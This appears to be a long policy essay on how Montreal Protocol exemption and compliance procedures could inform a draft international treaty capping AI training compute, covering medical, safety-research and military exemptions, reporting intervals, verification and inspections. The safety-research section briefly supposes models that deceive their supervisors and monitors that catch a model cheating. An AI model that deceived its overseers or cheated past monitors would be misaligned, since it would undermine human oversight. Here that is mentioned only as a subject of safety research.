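At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed to end halon and CFC production in developed countries sooner than planned, although some uses still had no substitute. They also adopted a test for exceptions there, in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and if it has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Using CFCs in refrigerators, for example, could pass the first half of the test because refrigeration keeps food safe, but it fails the second because other refrigerants work.

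A country that passes both halves must meet two more conditions before it is entitled to new chemicals. Its users must have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce how much they need and how much escapes. Existing stocks, including recycled chemicals, must also be too small or too impure to meet the need.

### An inhaler request from nomination to renewal

Asthma inhalers used CFCs to push out a measured dose of medicine. China could make CFCs for inhalers freely until its general phase-out date in 2010, after which it needed permission every year.

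China's request for 2014 was due in January 2013, because the parties would decide in October and countries must submit nominations nine months before the meeting (six for halons). The technology panel's medical experts then had to examine how much CFC the inhalers needed and for how long, whether factories could lose less of it, whether stocks could cover part of the need, and how patients could get alternatives sooner. Their report was due three months before the meeting. A working group open to all parties discussed it in June, and in October the parties approved about 235 tonnes.

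That permission lasted one year. The panel's later reports also had to identify uses that no longer qualified, so an applicant couldn't rely on an old approval. China's amount for 2010 had been about 970 tonnes. The parties also tightened the rules over time. Companies had to show that they were researching alternatives, and each request had to name the drug and the country where patients would use it. Inhalers that regulators first approved after 2000 generally didn't qualify.

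The procedure gave patients time to switch, but a feasible substitute can still cost more. Anupam Jena and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015 that insured Americans paid an average of $13.60 per prescription for the most common asthma inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the CFC version disappeared at the end of 2008.

### Laboratories, farms and quarantine

Since 1996 a standing exemption has let laboratories use small amounts of very pure chemicals without applying individually. The chemicals must come in containers such as cylinders under three litres, with labels that restrict them to laboratory use. The parties have removed some uses from the exemption, such as testing water for oil, once alternatives existed.

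The test for exempting methyl bromide, which farmers inject into soil to kill pests, is looser than the one for inhalers. Under Decision IX/6, adopted in 1997, a use is "critical" if losing the chemical would cause significant market disruption and the user has no feasible alternative. Growers had to show a threat to a market rather than to society, which is much easier. The parties approved these amounts for the United States, in tonnes.

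| Year | Approved | Year | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 2011 | 2,055 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 2012 | 1,023 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 2013 | 562 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 2014 | 442 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 2015 | 377 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 2016 | 235 |

The United States used about 25,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline year. Its limit had fallen to 30% of that by 2004, but for 2005, the first year of the nominal ban, the parties approved 37%, part of which had to come from stocks. The approved amounts then fell by an average of 29% a year, and the country requested no exemptions for 2017 or later. Annual review can evidently shrink even a generous exemption, although it took twelve years and growers had a strong lobby throughout.

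Quarantine uses of methyl bromide get no such review. Countries may use unlimited amounts to kill pests in traded goods, such as logs and fruit, as long as they report how much they use. World consumption for this purpose was about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026). More than 85% of it goes straight into the air after treatment (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025*, 2025). The concentration of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

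Alternatives exist for many of these treatments. New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by changing its methods, capturing the gas and leaving some fumigation to importing countries. Other governments have had little reason to follow, because the exemption never expires. The exemption is also vaguely defined. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes that the United States is the only country that counts treating soil for nursery plants as quarantine. Other countries classed it as an ordinary farm use, which growers had to justify until they gave it up.

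| Exemption | What the user must show | Limit on amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential use | Social need, no alternative, too little stock | Yes | Usually a year |
| Critical use | Market disruption, no alternative, too little stock | Yes | Usually a year |
| Laboratory | Purity, small containers, labels | No overall limit | Indefinite |
| Quarantine | That the treatment is for quarantine or before shipment | None | Indefinite |

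### How armed forces kept their halon

Armed forces used halon 1301 to put out fires in tanks, ships and aircraft before fuel or ammunition exploded. When developed countries had to stop making halons in January 1994, military users got no new production. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/14* records that the parties concluded none was necessary for 1994, because most uses had feasible alternatives and banked and recycled halon could supply the rest. The Secretariat's *Decision VI/8* repeats this conclusion for 1995. Neither decision mentions the military, which had to rely on stocks like everyone else. Later in the decade, the parties made an exception and let Russia produce some halon 2402.

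Defence ministries could accept this because the protocol never banned the use of halon. A British minister told Parliament that the policy was to control "the production and supply of halons, not their use" (Hansard's *HC Deb 09 February 1994 vol 237 cc302-3W* (1994)). The US Defense Department built up a reserve of halon collected from equipment it was retiring. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that armed forces still have 3,200 to 5,900 tonnes of halon 1301 in equipment and storage, out of about 31,000 worldwide.

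The US Clean Air Act contains a national security exemption, which lets the president order the production and use of three halons and one CFC at a particular site or on a ship if adequate substitutes are unavailable. The order is allowed only to the extent that it is consistent with the Montreal Protocol. Congress thus accepted that a treaty could limit what the armed forces could obtain, at least for fire extinguishers and refrigerants.

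Relying on stocks has worked for over thirty years, but airlines may soon run out. The panel expects the available halon 1301 to last until about 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. A panel member told delegates in July 2026 that the industry has one serious alternative for cargo holds and is unwilling to pay for its development, partly because Europe might restrict it (UNEP Ozone Secretariat). Airlines may therefore ask for new halon production. The essential-use procedure would suit them poorly, because aircraft refill their extinguishers in many countries and no government can work out its own airlines' annual needs. India asked for a simpler procedure at the July meeting, but the parties closed the discussion without a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin).

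### The carve-outs in the draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues would let their technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised training run above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

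The draft doesn't require applicants to show they need the run, and the exceptions have no expiry date. An approval for "medical technology" could therefore become something like the quarantine exemption, with developers describing more and more of their work as medical.

However, it is sensible to judge whether an AI model is safe before asking whether it is needed. The ozone parties knew that every tonne of CFC did harm, so they only had to ask whether a use was worth the harm. But a large AI model may be harmless. If tests show that a weather model can only forecast the weather, its developer shouldn't have to prove that society can't function without it. The need test should apply only to models whose safety is in doubt.

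Even self-driving cars can fall into this group. A model trained only on road footage is probably safe to exempt, but Waymo's research model EMMA builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. An exemption for a driving system like EMMA could also cover the training of the general-purpose model it builds on.

A procedure that combined the draft treaty with the ozone test might work like this:

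1. A government applies on behalf of a developer. It states the purpose, the maximum FLOP, the training data and the site.
2. Within 30 days the technical body approves the run if the model will clearly be narrow and harmless.
3. Otherwise a review panel has 60 days to examine whether the run is necessary, and whether an existing model, permitted further training or a smaller model would do.
4. The Executive Council decides, and publishes its reasons for any civilian run.
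5. Inspectors test the model during training and can stop the run.
6. Permission to use the finished model lapses after a year unless the council renews it. If permission lapses, the developer deletes the weights.

The last step replaces the yearly quota of CFCs for inhalers, because a developer needs only one training run and would have no production left to reduce the following year. It works only if the model's weights never leave a monitored site. A leaked model is like escaped CFCs, except that a single leak can supply users worldwide.

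The vetoes might lead to trading at step 4, with Washington approving a doubtful Chinese run in exchange for Beijing approving a doubtful American one. Publishing the reasons would make such deals more embarrassing, and a limit on total exempt computation that fell every year would make them less harmful.

### A request for a large medical model

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that reads scans, notes and test results and suggests diagnoses. Better diagnosis clearly serves health. But the model would need broad knowledge and reasoning, so inspectors couldn't treat it as narrow, and the hospitals would have to show that no alternative would work.

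Their obvious alternative is to adapt an existing model. The draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP for this, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so the hospitals could train it on

10²³ ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

The PubMed Central archive has about ten million full-text medical articles. At 6,000 tokens each, they come to 60 billion tokens, so the hospitals could train on the entire archive seven times without an exemption. Scans would use more of the allowance, but the panel should probably refuse the request until the hospitals have tried this and measured which diagnoses the adapted model still misses.

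If those results were bad enough, the hospitals would have a reasonable case for an exemption. Doctors could then use the model through a monitored server, and inspectors would check that it was no better than existing models at, for example, designing pathogens. The inhaler exemption carried a limited risk, because the 235 tonnes of CFCs that China received could do only so much damage, whatever the factories did with them. A medical model of this size would be different because it would have many abilities that no doctor had asked for.

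Waiting may also solve the problem, because better training methods could eventually bring the model's compute requirements under a fixed cap. The hospitals would then need only the inspectors' ordinary approval, not an exemption. If the cap fell as fast as compute requirements, the panel would receive more exemption requests like this one.

### A request for safety research above the cap

Small research projects wouldn't need an exemption, because the draft lets a university train any model below 10²² FLOP without approval, much as a laboratory can buy a small bottle of a banned solvent. The exception for safety evaluations would also matter less than it seems, because testing a finished model involves little or no training.

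Much larger projects could still manage without new training. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and there are more now. The draft lets people keep using these models, many of which have public weights. Researchers can use them to study how a large model represents a lie, or whether a monitor catches the model cheating.

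The stock of existing models is no use to someone who wants to change how a model learns. Suppose a team has a training method that seems to stop small models from deceiving their supervisors. To find out whether it works at 10²⁵ FLOP, the team wants to train two models with that much compute, one with the method and one without. The purpose is safety, and the team can't run the test on existing models because their training is over.

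The panel should first ask for the same comparison at 10²², 10²³ and just under 10²⁴ FLOP. If the effect is steady across all three, the larger runs may add little. If it weakens as the models grow, the team has a better case for the exemption, but the experiment is also more dangerous because the method may fail on the larger model. The team should work at an isolated site and delete both models afterwards.

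I would grant exemptions only for models no larger or more capable than those that already exist. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is within that limit, as long as better training methods don't make the resulting model more capable than existing ones. Training a more capable model to learn whether people can control it would do what the treaty prohibits, so the parties should respond to such a request by deciding whether to raise the cap for everyone.

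The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its research exemptions small. A country may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack, and must make most of it at a single small facility open to inspection. An AI treaty could similarly put all exempt safety research at one or two sites and limit their combined computation each year. Without a shared limit, every AI company would have a reason to classify its next model as safety research.

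### What AI law leaves out for defence

Existing AI law mostly exempts military uses. The Council of Europe's convention has exclusions for defence and national security, though security activities must still respect international law. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. If someone later uses such a system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies from then on.

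That approach can work for rules about use. A police force that adopts a military face-recognition system can comply with the Act from the first day of use. A training cap is different, because the prohibited training run is already over by the time a military model reaches a civilian user.

### The case against a military exemption

A military exemption could make the agreement ineffective, even with modest hardware. Ten thousand H100s at 50% utilisation can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Large companies have data centres many times that size, and they also work for armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government could therefore order a run as a defence project after its civilian regulator had prohibited it.

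If nobody knows how to control a model above a certain level, an army's copy is as dangerous as a company's, and the army is more likely to connect it to weapons. Rival governments would also assume the worst about each other's secret programmes. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI treaty that exempted armed forces would make a similar AI programme legal.

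### The case that major powers will insist on one

Governments expect AI to matter in war, and a state that gives up military training runs has to trust that its rivals have done the same. Refusing a military exception can keep powerful states out of a treaty. When the 1997 landmine treaty was negotiated, the United States asked for an exception for the mines that protected South Korea. The other countries refused, and the United States stayed out, as did China and Russia. The treaty still did a lot of good without them, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would do very little.

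But major powers have accepted limits on their most important weapons when a rival accepted the same limits and each could check the other's compliance, as in the Washington Naval Treaty and the US–Soviet missile agreements, which covered only military equipment. So major powers don't always need a military exemption before they will sign. They probably do when one side can't verify the treaty, and at present neither the United States nor China could verify the other's military computing.

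### Confidential review of military requests

An ozone-style procedure would require a government to disclose what it wanted and why no alternative would work. States have done this for some sensitive industries. Russia, for example, obtained yearly permission to use CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, in its aerospace industry. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* lists one of these decisions. A rival could learn little about a rocket from Russia's need for a solvent. But if the United States explained that it needed a new AI model because existing ones couldn't detect a certain kind of submarine, China would learn something it could use immediately.

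Negotiators could limit the review to a few cleared experts, but they would have to include Chinese experts for American requests and American experts for Chinese ones. If a government withheld its purpose, the experts could only count the computation involved and couldn't judge whether the exemption was necessary.

Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for counting without asking about purpose. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from normal inspection to fuel a submarine. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it is withdrawing and promise not to make weapons with it, but it needn't reveal classified details of the submarine. This approach suits uranium because the amount limits how many bombs a country could make, but it doesn't suit military training runs above the cap, since one run could produce the dangerous model.

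Confidentiality is much more useful for inspecting military data centres than for approving exemptions. Scher and colleagues would give sensitive sites more automated monitoring and foreign inspectors less access to them. They note that training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so an army limited to slow cables could run its models but not train large ones. Inspectors would check the cables and the power supply without learning what the models were doing. Scher and colleagues accept that special treatment for some sites may look unfair. New training methods that tolerate slow connections would also make the cable check less effective.

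### Existing models as the military stock

Armed forces could instead rely on existing models, as they relied on existing stocks of halon. They could keep every model that existed on an agreed date, run it on any chips within monitored sites, and adapt each with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. They would get no exemption for new training above the cap. Like the halon rules, this would restrict production but not use.

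The arrangement would work better for AI than it did for halon in one respect, because running a model doesn't use it up the way putting out a fire uses up the gas. Chips do wear out, so the parties would have to allow replacements, which the draft treaty already provides for in its limits on chip production.

But the stocks would be unequal. If American companies had the best models on the agreed date, China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage. Both governments would also want to finish one more large training run before the deadline. Negotiators could reduce the rush by choosing a date earlier than the start of the talks. Each government could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its military models, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Inspectors could later check that a model was on the list without reading it. The fingerprints wouldn't prove when someone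 trained a model, so governments would have to deposit them early.

Secret use of old models would remain a serious weakness, though a smaller one than letting an army train whatever it wants. The army could run thousands of copies of these models to write better training software, and inspectors at a sealed site might never find out.

| Option | What a state must disclose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
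| Blanket exclusion | Nothing | Prohibited runs continue as military projects |
| Confidential review | Amount, site and ideally purpose | Rivals learn military secrets, or can't judge need |
| Existing models and chips | Sites, chips and model fingerprints | Unequal stocks and hidden use |

Relying on existing models and chips looks like the best of these options. Armed forces would keep something valuable, and neither government would have to explain its war plans. Washington or Beijing may still find this unacceptable. If so, it would be more honest to write a treaty that openly covers only civilian training than one that is presented as a cap on all training but exempts the armed forces in a late article, because other governments would know what the treaty covers.

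Armed forces might also ask for an emergency clause, in case a country outside the treaty trained a much stronger model. The ozone parties have one for methyl bromide, which lets a country use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency and explain why afterwards. Explaining afterwards would be too late for a training run, so the United States and China should both have to approve any emergency run before it starts, with inspectors from each at the site.

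## Responding when a party falls short

A government can still miss its targets after receiving extra time, money and exemptions. The ozone parties usually respond by finding out what went wrong and helping to fix it. Parties to an AI treaty could treat late reports the same way, but they would also need to stop a prohibited training run within days.

### How the ozone committee works

Article 8 of the Montreal Protocol left the parties to design a non-compliance procedure later. The United States had proposed a detailed one near the end of the 1987 negotiations, but some European delegates suspected this was a tactic to clutter the agenda (Victor 1996, *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*). The parties adopted a permanent version in 1992 and amended it in 1998.

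UNEP's *Annex II* (1998) gives the current rules. The Implementation Committee has ten member countries, elected for two years, and normally meets twice a year. The text requires only "equitable geographical distribution", which in practice means two members from each of the UN's five regional groups. A case can reach the committee in three ways:

- Another party complains in writing and supplies evidence. The accused party has three months to reply, and the secretariat must pass the case on within six.
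- The secretariat notices a possible breach and asks for an explanation. If the problem remains unresolved after three months, it informs the committee.
- A party reports that it can't comply despite its best efforts.

The committee looks for the cause and usually agrees with the country on an action plan with annual targets. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and countries involved in a case can't help write the recommendation. The Meeting of the Parties then decides what to do, using a list of possible responses: assistance (item A), a formal caution (item B), and suspension of rights under the protocol, such as trade or funding (item C).

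Most cases end quietly. For example, Russia reported exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs in 2009 to a country outside the relevant amendments. According to UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27*, the parties took no further action because Russia had since tightened its rules.

In its early years, the committee mostly worked on getting countries to report missing data. In 1993 it invited nine countries to explain why they hadn't reported their baselines. Six attended, and five countries provided the figures at the meeting or shortly before it. Mauritania held out until the committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status and the funding that came with it, then sent its data within days. Victor concludes that the committee's soft methods work better when backed by a threat.

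One empty seat can stop a committee this small from meeting. In November 2025 the Eastern European countries couldn't agree on a candidate for one seat, and the committee could not meet without all ten members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, where they elected Azerbaijan after Uzbekistan withdrew (UNEP, *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties*, 2026). An AI treaty should let committee members stay on until the parties elect their successors.

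### Russia's missed deadline

In 1992 Russia made about 10% of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals and was the main supplier to the other former Soviet countries. Like other developed countries, it had to stop using CFCs by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they might miss the deadline. Russia wanted up to five more years. The committee treated the announcement as self-reporting.

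*Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes the legal arguments that followed. Russia pointed out that the Soviet Union had ratified the protocol. This argument was weak, because Russia had ratified the London Amendment in its own name in January 1992. Russia also called the Soviet collapse a case of force majeure, an event beyond a government's control that excuses it from an obligation, and complained about having to pay into the Multilateral Fund to help countries richer than itself.

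When the parties met in Vienna in December 1995, they refused to move the deadline but in effect accepted that Russia would miss it. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export to developed countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided that nobody re-exported the chemicals. This implied a ban on exports to other developed countries. The decision also recommended international aid, which Russia would receive only if it settled any problems with the committee. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the meeting declared the decision adopted by consensus, a practice Werksman calls "consensus minus one".

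Russia wasn't eligible for the Multilateral Fund, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. The GEF set aside $60 million and released it in three stages. Russia had to answer the committee's questions satisfactorily before the second stage, which gave the committee influence. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, but supplied them once the committee refused to approve its plan without them. Russia also began controlling its exports in July 1996, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*.

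Russian CFC consumption fell from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, when the limit was zero apart from essential uses. Aid does not account for all of this drop. A GEF study attributes part of the region's decline to the economic transition, and Russia had met its earlier limits mainly because its industry had collapsed.

The aid also had a serious gap, because it paid factories that used CFCs to switch to something else but paid nothing to the plants that made CFCs. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) explains that users had little reason to switch while producers kept selling them cheap CFCs. In October 1998 ten donor countries pledged $19 million to close the plants, according to *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*, an article on the environmental news site edie.

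The next month the parties agreed on yearly targets with Russia. UNEP's *Decision X/26* required Russia to reduce CFC consumption to 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and end production by 1 June 2000. The parties also issued a formal caution that they would consider trade measures to cut off its supply of CFCs and halons if it failed. Russia missed its targets for both years, and production went up.

| Year | Russian production of ozone-depleting chemicals (ODP tonnes) |
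|---|---|
| 1998 | 14,196 |
| 1999 | 18,778 |
| 2000 | 28,975 |

In October 2000 the World Bank and Russia signed a $26.2 million agreement to close the plants (edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*). CFC production ended on 20 December, according to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*. The bank paid seven companies $17.3 million in compensation only after confirming that their plants had closed, and it planned to monitor them for five years (edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*). The compensation came to about $600 for each tonne they had made in 2000. UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* notes that Russia's data for 2001 confirmed the phase-out. The parties never carried out their threat of further trade measures.

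Paying the producers probably mattered most. Production doubled after the caution and stopped once the companies knew what they would be paid to close. The committee contributed mainly by making the money conditional on a plan that outsiders could check.

Russia was almost five years late in giving up CFCs, which the ozone layer could tolerate because other developed countries had already given up nearly all of theirs. But a government that ignored an AI treaty's training cap for five years could build every model the treaty was supposed to prevent.

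### Help or punishment

Lawyers and political scientists were debating cases like Russia's at the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that when they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or staff, or the change takes longer than expected. Penalties are expensive to impose and don't fix any of these problems, so Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, discussion and help.

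George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often comply because treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it makes governments act very differently from how they otherwise would. Cheating on a deep treaty brings larger gains, so the parties need larger penalties to prevent it.

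A simple calculation shows what this means for AI. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a secret training run, the other parties would detect it with probability *p*, and they would then impose a penalty *L*. The government has no reason to cheat if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If the run is worth $2 billion and the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion to deter a violation. Raising the chance of detection to 50% halves that to $4 billion, so good inspections can partly replace harsh penalties. But a government that expected a decisive military advantage might value the run at far more than $2 billion, and no realistic fine would deter it.

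Both sides could cite the Russian case as support. Russia was short of money, and help solved the problem. But the help came with conditions, and Russian companies were profiting from a breach that continued after a caution. A strict training cap would require much more change than the ozone limits required of most countries. The argument of Downs and colleagues is therefore the better guide to deliberate breaches of a cap, though Chayes and Chayes are probably right about paperwork failures.

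Strict limits can also lead to weak enforcement. Victor found that countries unsure of meeting the ozone limits resisted a strong enforcement procedure. The United States lost enthusiasm too, because it didn't want to be found in breach over its payments to the Multilateral Fund. Victor recommends negotiating the limits and the response to breaches together. AI negotiators should follow this advice, since a government that has already accepted a cap has reason to weaken its enforcement.

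### Which AI breaches a committee could handle

| Breach | Likely cause | Could an ozone-style committee handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A late report | Too few staff | Yes |
| A weak national regulator | Lack of money or expertise | Yes, if international inspectors cover the gap |
| A company that defies its government | Profit | Only after someone has stopped the run |
| A secret state programme | A deliberate decision | No |

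Late reports would be common under an AI agreement. In 2023, 17.7% of the ozone parties missed the deadline for their annual data, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). That is about 35 countries, more than thirty years after the reporting system began. If Kenya sent its chip figures three months late, a committee could find out why and, if the cause was a lack of staff, pay for a clerk.

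A weak regulator is more urgent, because foreign developers may notice the weakness before the committee does. The action plan could require new laws within a year and trained inspectors within two. Until then, the treaty's own inspectors would have to watch the country's larger data centres.

When a company breaks the rules against its government's wishes, that government is a potential ally. The ozone committee has handled this situation badly. The Environmental Investigation Agency points out that the committee considers only production that governments report, so it doesn't treat illegal production as a compliance issue. It therefore didn't consider China's illegal CFC-11 production. Emissions rose for about six years before scientists reported them, then fell quickly once China closed illegal plants. A willing government can evidently stop its companies once it knows what they are doing,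 but in this case detection was slow.

A committee could do little about a secret state programme. The government wouldn't report itself or invite visitors, and its official data would look normal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could block a finding against its own programme if its veto applied to such decisions. If the accused had no vote, its main rival would be the only judge. The technical body should therefore establish the facts and publish them without asking the council.

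### Why annual reports are too slow

Countries must report their ozone data for 2027 by 30 September 2028. If a country exceeds its limit through extra production in January 2027, the other parties may not hear of it until 20 months later. The secretariat then asks for an explanation, and the country has three months to respond. By then the parties will probably have held their 2028 meeting, so their first decision could come in late 2029, nearly three years after the breach.

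In those first 20 months, 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could complete about 260 training runs at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

To be useful, a report has to arrive while inspectors can still stop the run. An H100 at 50% utilisation performs about 4.95 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. For *N* chips and a cap of *C* FLOP, the longest safe interval between reports is

*C* ÷ (*N* × 4.95 × 10¹⁴) − response time.

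The response time includes noticing the problem and reaching the site. Suppose this takes three days, which would be fast for an international organisation.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Longest interval | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 20 days | 6.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | None | 234 days | 231 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | None | 23 days | 20 days |

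With a cap of 10²⁴, weekly reports would be enough for clusters of up to about 2,300 chips, and daily reports for up to about 5,900. Above 7,800 chips, no report could arrive in time, because the run would take less than three days. Large data centres would therefore need advance approval of each large run, plus automatic monitoring that raises an alarm within minutes and can pause the chips. With a cap of 10²⁶, a report every two weeks would be enough even for 100,000 chips. A looser cap is therefore much easier to enforce, but it allows more dangerous models.

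Small clusters could report once a quarter. This would spare most universities a lot of work and free inspectors to watch the few sites where a breach could happen overnight.

### Checking what a data centre reports

Fast reporting helps only if the reports are accurate. The ozone parties have no independent experts who check national data, which the Environmental Investigation Agency contrasts with the technical reviews under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Independent checks matter less for CFCs, which scientists can measure in the air, than for AI training, which can't be detected that way.

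Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways to check the large-scale use of chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, which could keep signed records of the chips' work. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, for example to record data passing between them or measure their power use. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The idea is that a government would have to defeat several at once.

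A check of a declared data centre might require the operator to report every job and store sealed records of it, such as copies of a model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would then choose a few segments at random and repeat the computation on hardware they trust. If the operator said the chips were answering questions when they were really training a model, the repeated computation wouldn't match the recorded traffic.

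Adding up the reported operations wouldn't be accurate enough to detect a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation perform about 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations. The hidden run would be 7.8% of this, which ordinary variation in utilisation could easily mask. For 100,000 chips, it would be only 0.78%.

Random checks are much better at finding small hidden jobs. If a share *h* of the month's work is hidden and inspectors test *n* random segments, the chance that they find at least one hidden segment is

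1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Inspectors have to run more tests at larger sites. At a data centre with 10,000 chips, 30 tests give a 91% chance of detection, while one with 100,000 chips would need about 310 tests for the same chance. Both figures hold only if the tests recognise a hidden segment every time, which nobody has shown at this scale.

Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the necessary devices. The methods could also help a government spy on companies or gain control over their chips, so the devices would have to reveal as little as possible. Equipment inside declared sites would not find undeclared ones, so the parties would depend on chip registers, electricity records, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies to find them.

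### Inspections and protective actions

Scher and colleagues would let parties pass intelligence to the treaty's technical body and ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The idea comes from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request such an inspection, and the convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request by a three-quarters majority. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site.

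These periods add up to five days, in which 10,000 H100s could finish two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors might still find the chips, but by then engineers could have copied the model elsewhere and wiped the records. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors access within a day, or include a way to pause the chips while inspectors travel.

Governments may also be reluctant to request inspections. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none requested a challenge inspection, even though several accused others of breaches. A request is a public accusation, and it embarrasses the government that made it if inspectors find nothing. Random inspections avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

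The harshest response in the draft treaty is a "protective action". Given credible evidence that a country is preparing to build superintelligence, the parties may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate action against them as a provocation.

The threat of bombing a data centre might deter a small country that has only one. But it is hard to believe that the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre, or that China would keep its promise not to retaliate. The legal basis is also doubtful, since the UN Charter overrides other treaties and permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. And if the intelligence is wrong, the parties could bomb computers used for something else, such as running a hospital.

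| Response | Time to stop a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Help and an action plan | Months or years | The run finishes first |
| Stopping chip deliveries | Doesn't stop the current run | The country keeps the chips it has |
| Challenge inspection | About five days on the chemical weapons timetable | The country may refuse |
| Remote pause of monitored chips | Minutes to hours | Ordinary users lose service, and someone may abuse the power |
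| Protective action | Hours to weeks | Retaliation or war |

Between the United States and China, the most realistic penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops complying too. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much each country values the other's restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. If so, each would lose a lot by provoking the other into leaving, and the main danger would be a mistaken belief that the other was already cheating. Their proposal in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* fits this diagnosis, since it calls for constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI that governments can verify and independent auditors can check. Audits would do less good if one government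 thought it could win a race outright, because it would then have a reason to cheat even with perfect information about its rival.

### A slow track and a fast track

An AI treaty could send paperwork problems to a committee like the ozone one and possible training violations to an emergency team. A clause might read:

> A case goes to the emergency team if a party can't account for 1,000 or more H100-equivalents, or if monitoring suggests an unapproved run above the training cap. The party shall pause the chips it can locate within 12 hours and admit inspectors to any suspected site within 24. All other cases go to the Implementation Committee.

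A thousand H100s need 23 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have some time to find missing chips. Kenya has fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents in total, so its counting mistakes could not reach the emergency threshold of 1,000 missing. India has 50,000 and would reach the threshold if it lost track of 2% of them.

One objection is that parties will argue about which track a case belongs on. If chips are missing, the accused government will blame a clerical error, while its rival will allege a secret programme. Looking for the true motive wouldn't settle the argument, because motives can be mixed. Russia really was short of money in 1995, but it also wanted to keep earning from its exports.

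For this reason the clause depends on the number of chips and operations, not on intent. The parties can still dispute the count while the chips are idle. A false alarm would be fairly cheap. At $2 an hour for each chip, pausing 10,000 H100s for five days costs $2.4 million, and the treaty's fund could repay the owner if inspectors found nothing. If they found an honest mistake, the case would move to the committee for an action plan.

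No wording would prevent every dispute. A government could claim that the alarm came from a faulty sensor, or that a rival had invented the evidence to get inside a military site. Inspectors from a third country could visit first, and the treaty could limit how many inspections one party may request each year. If the United States or China still refused access, the other would have to decide whether to keep observing the cap. With a deadline for access, it would at least know when to treat a delay as a refusal.

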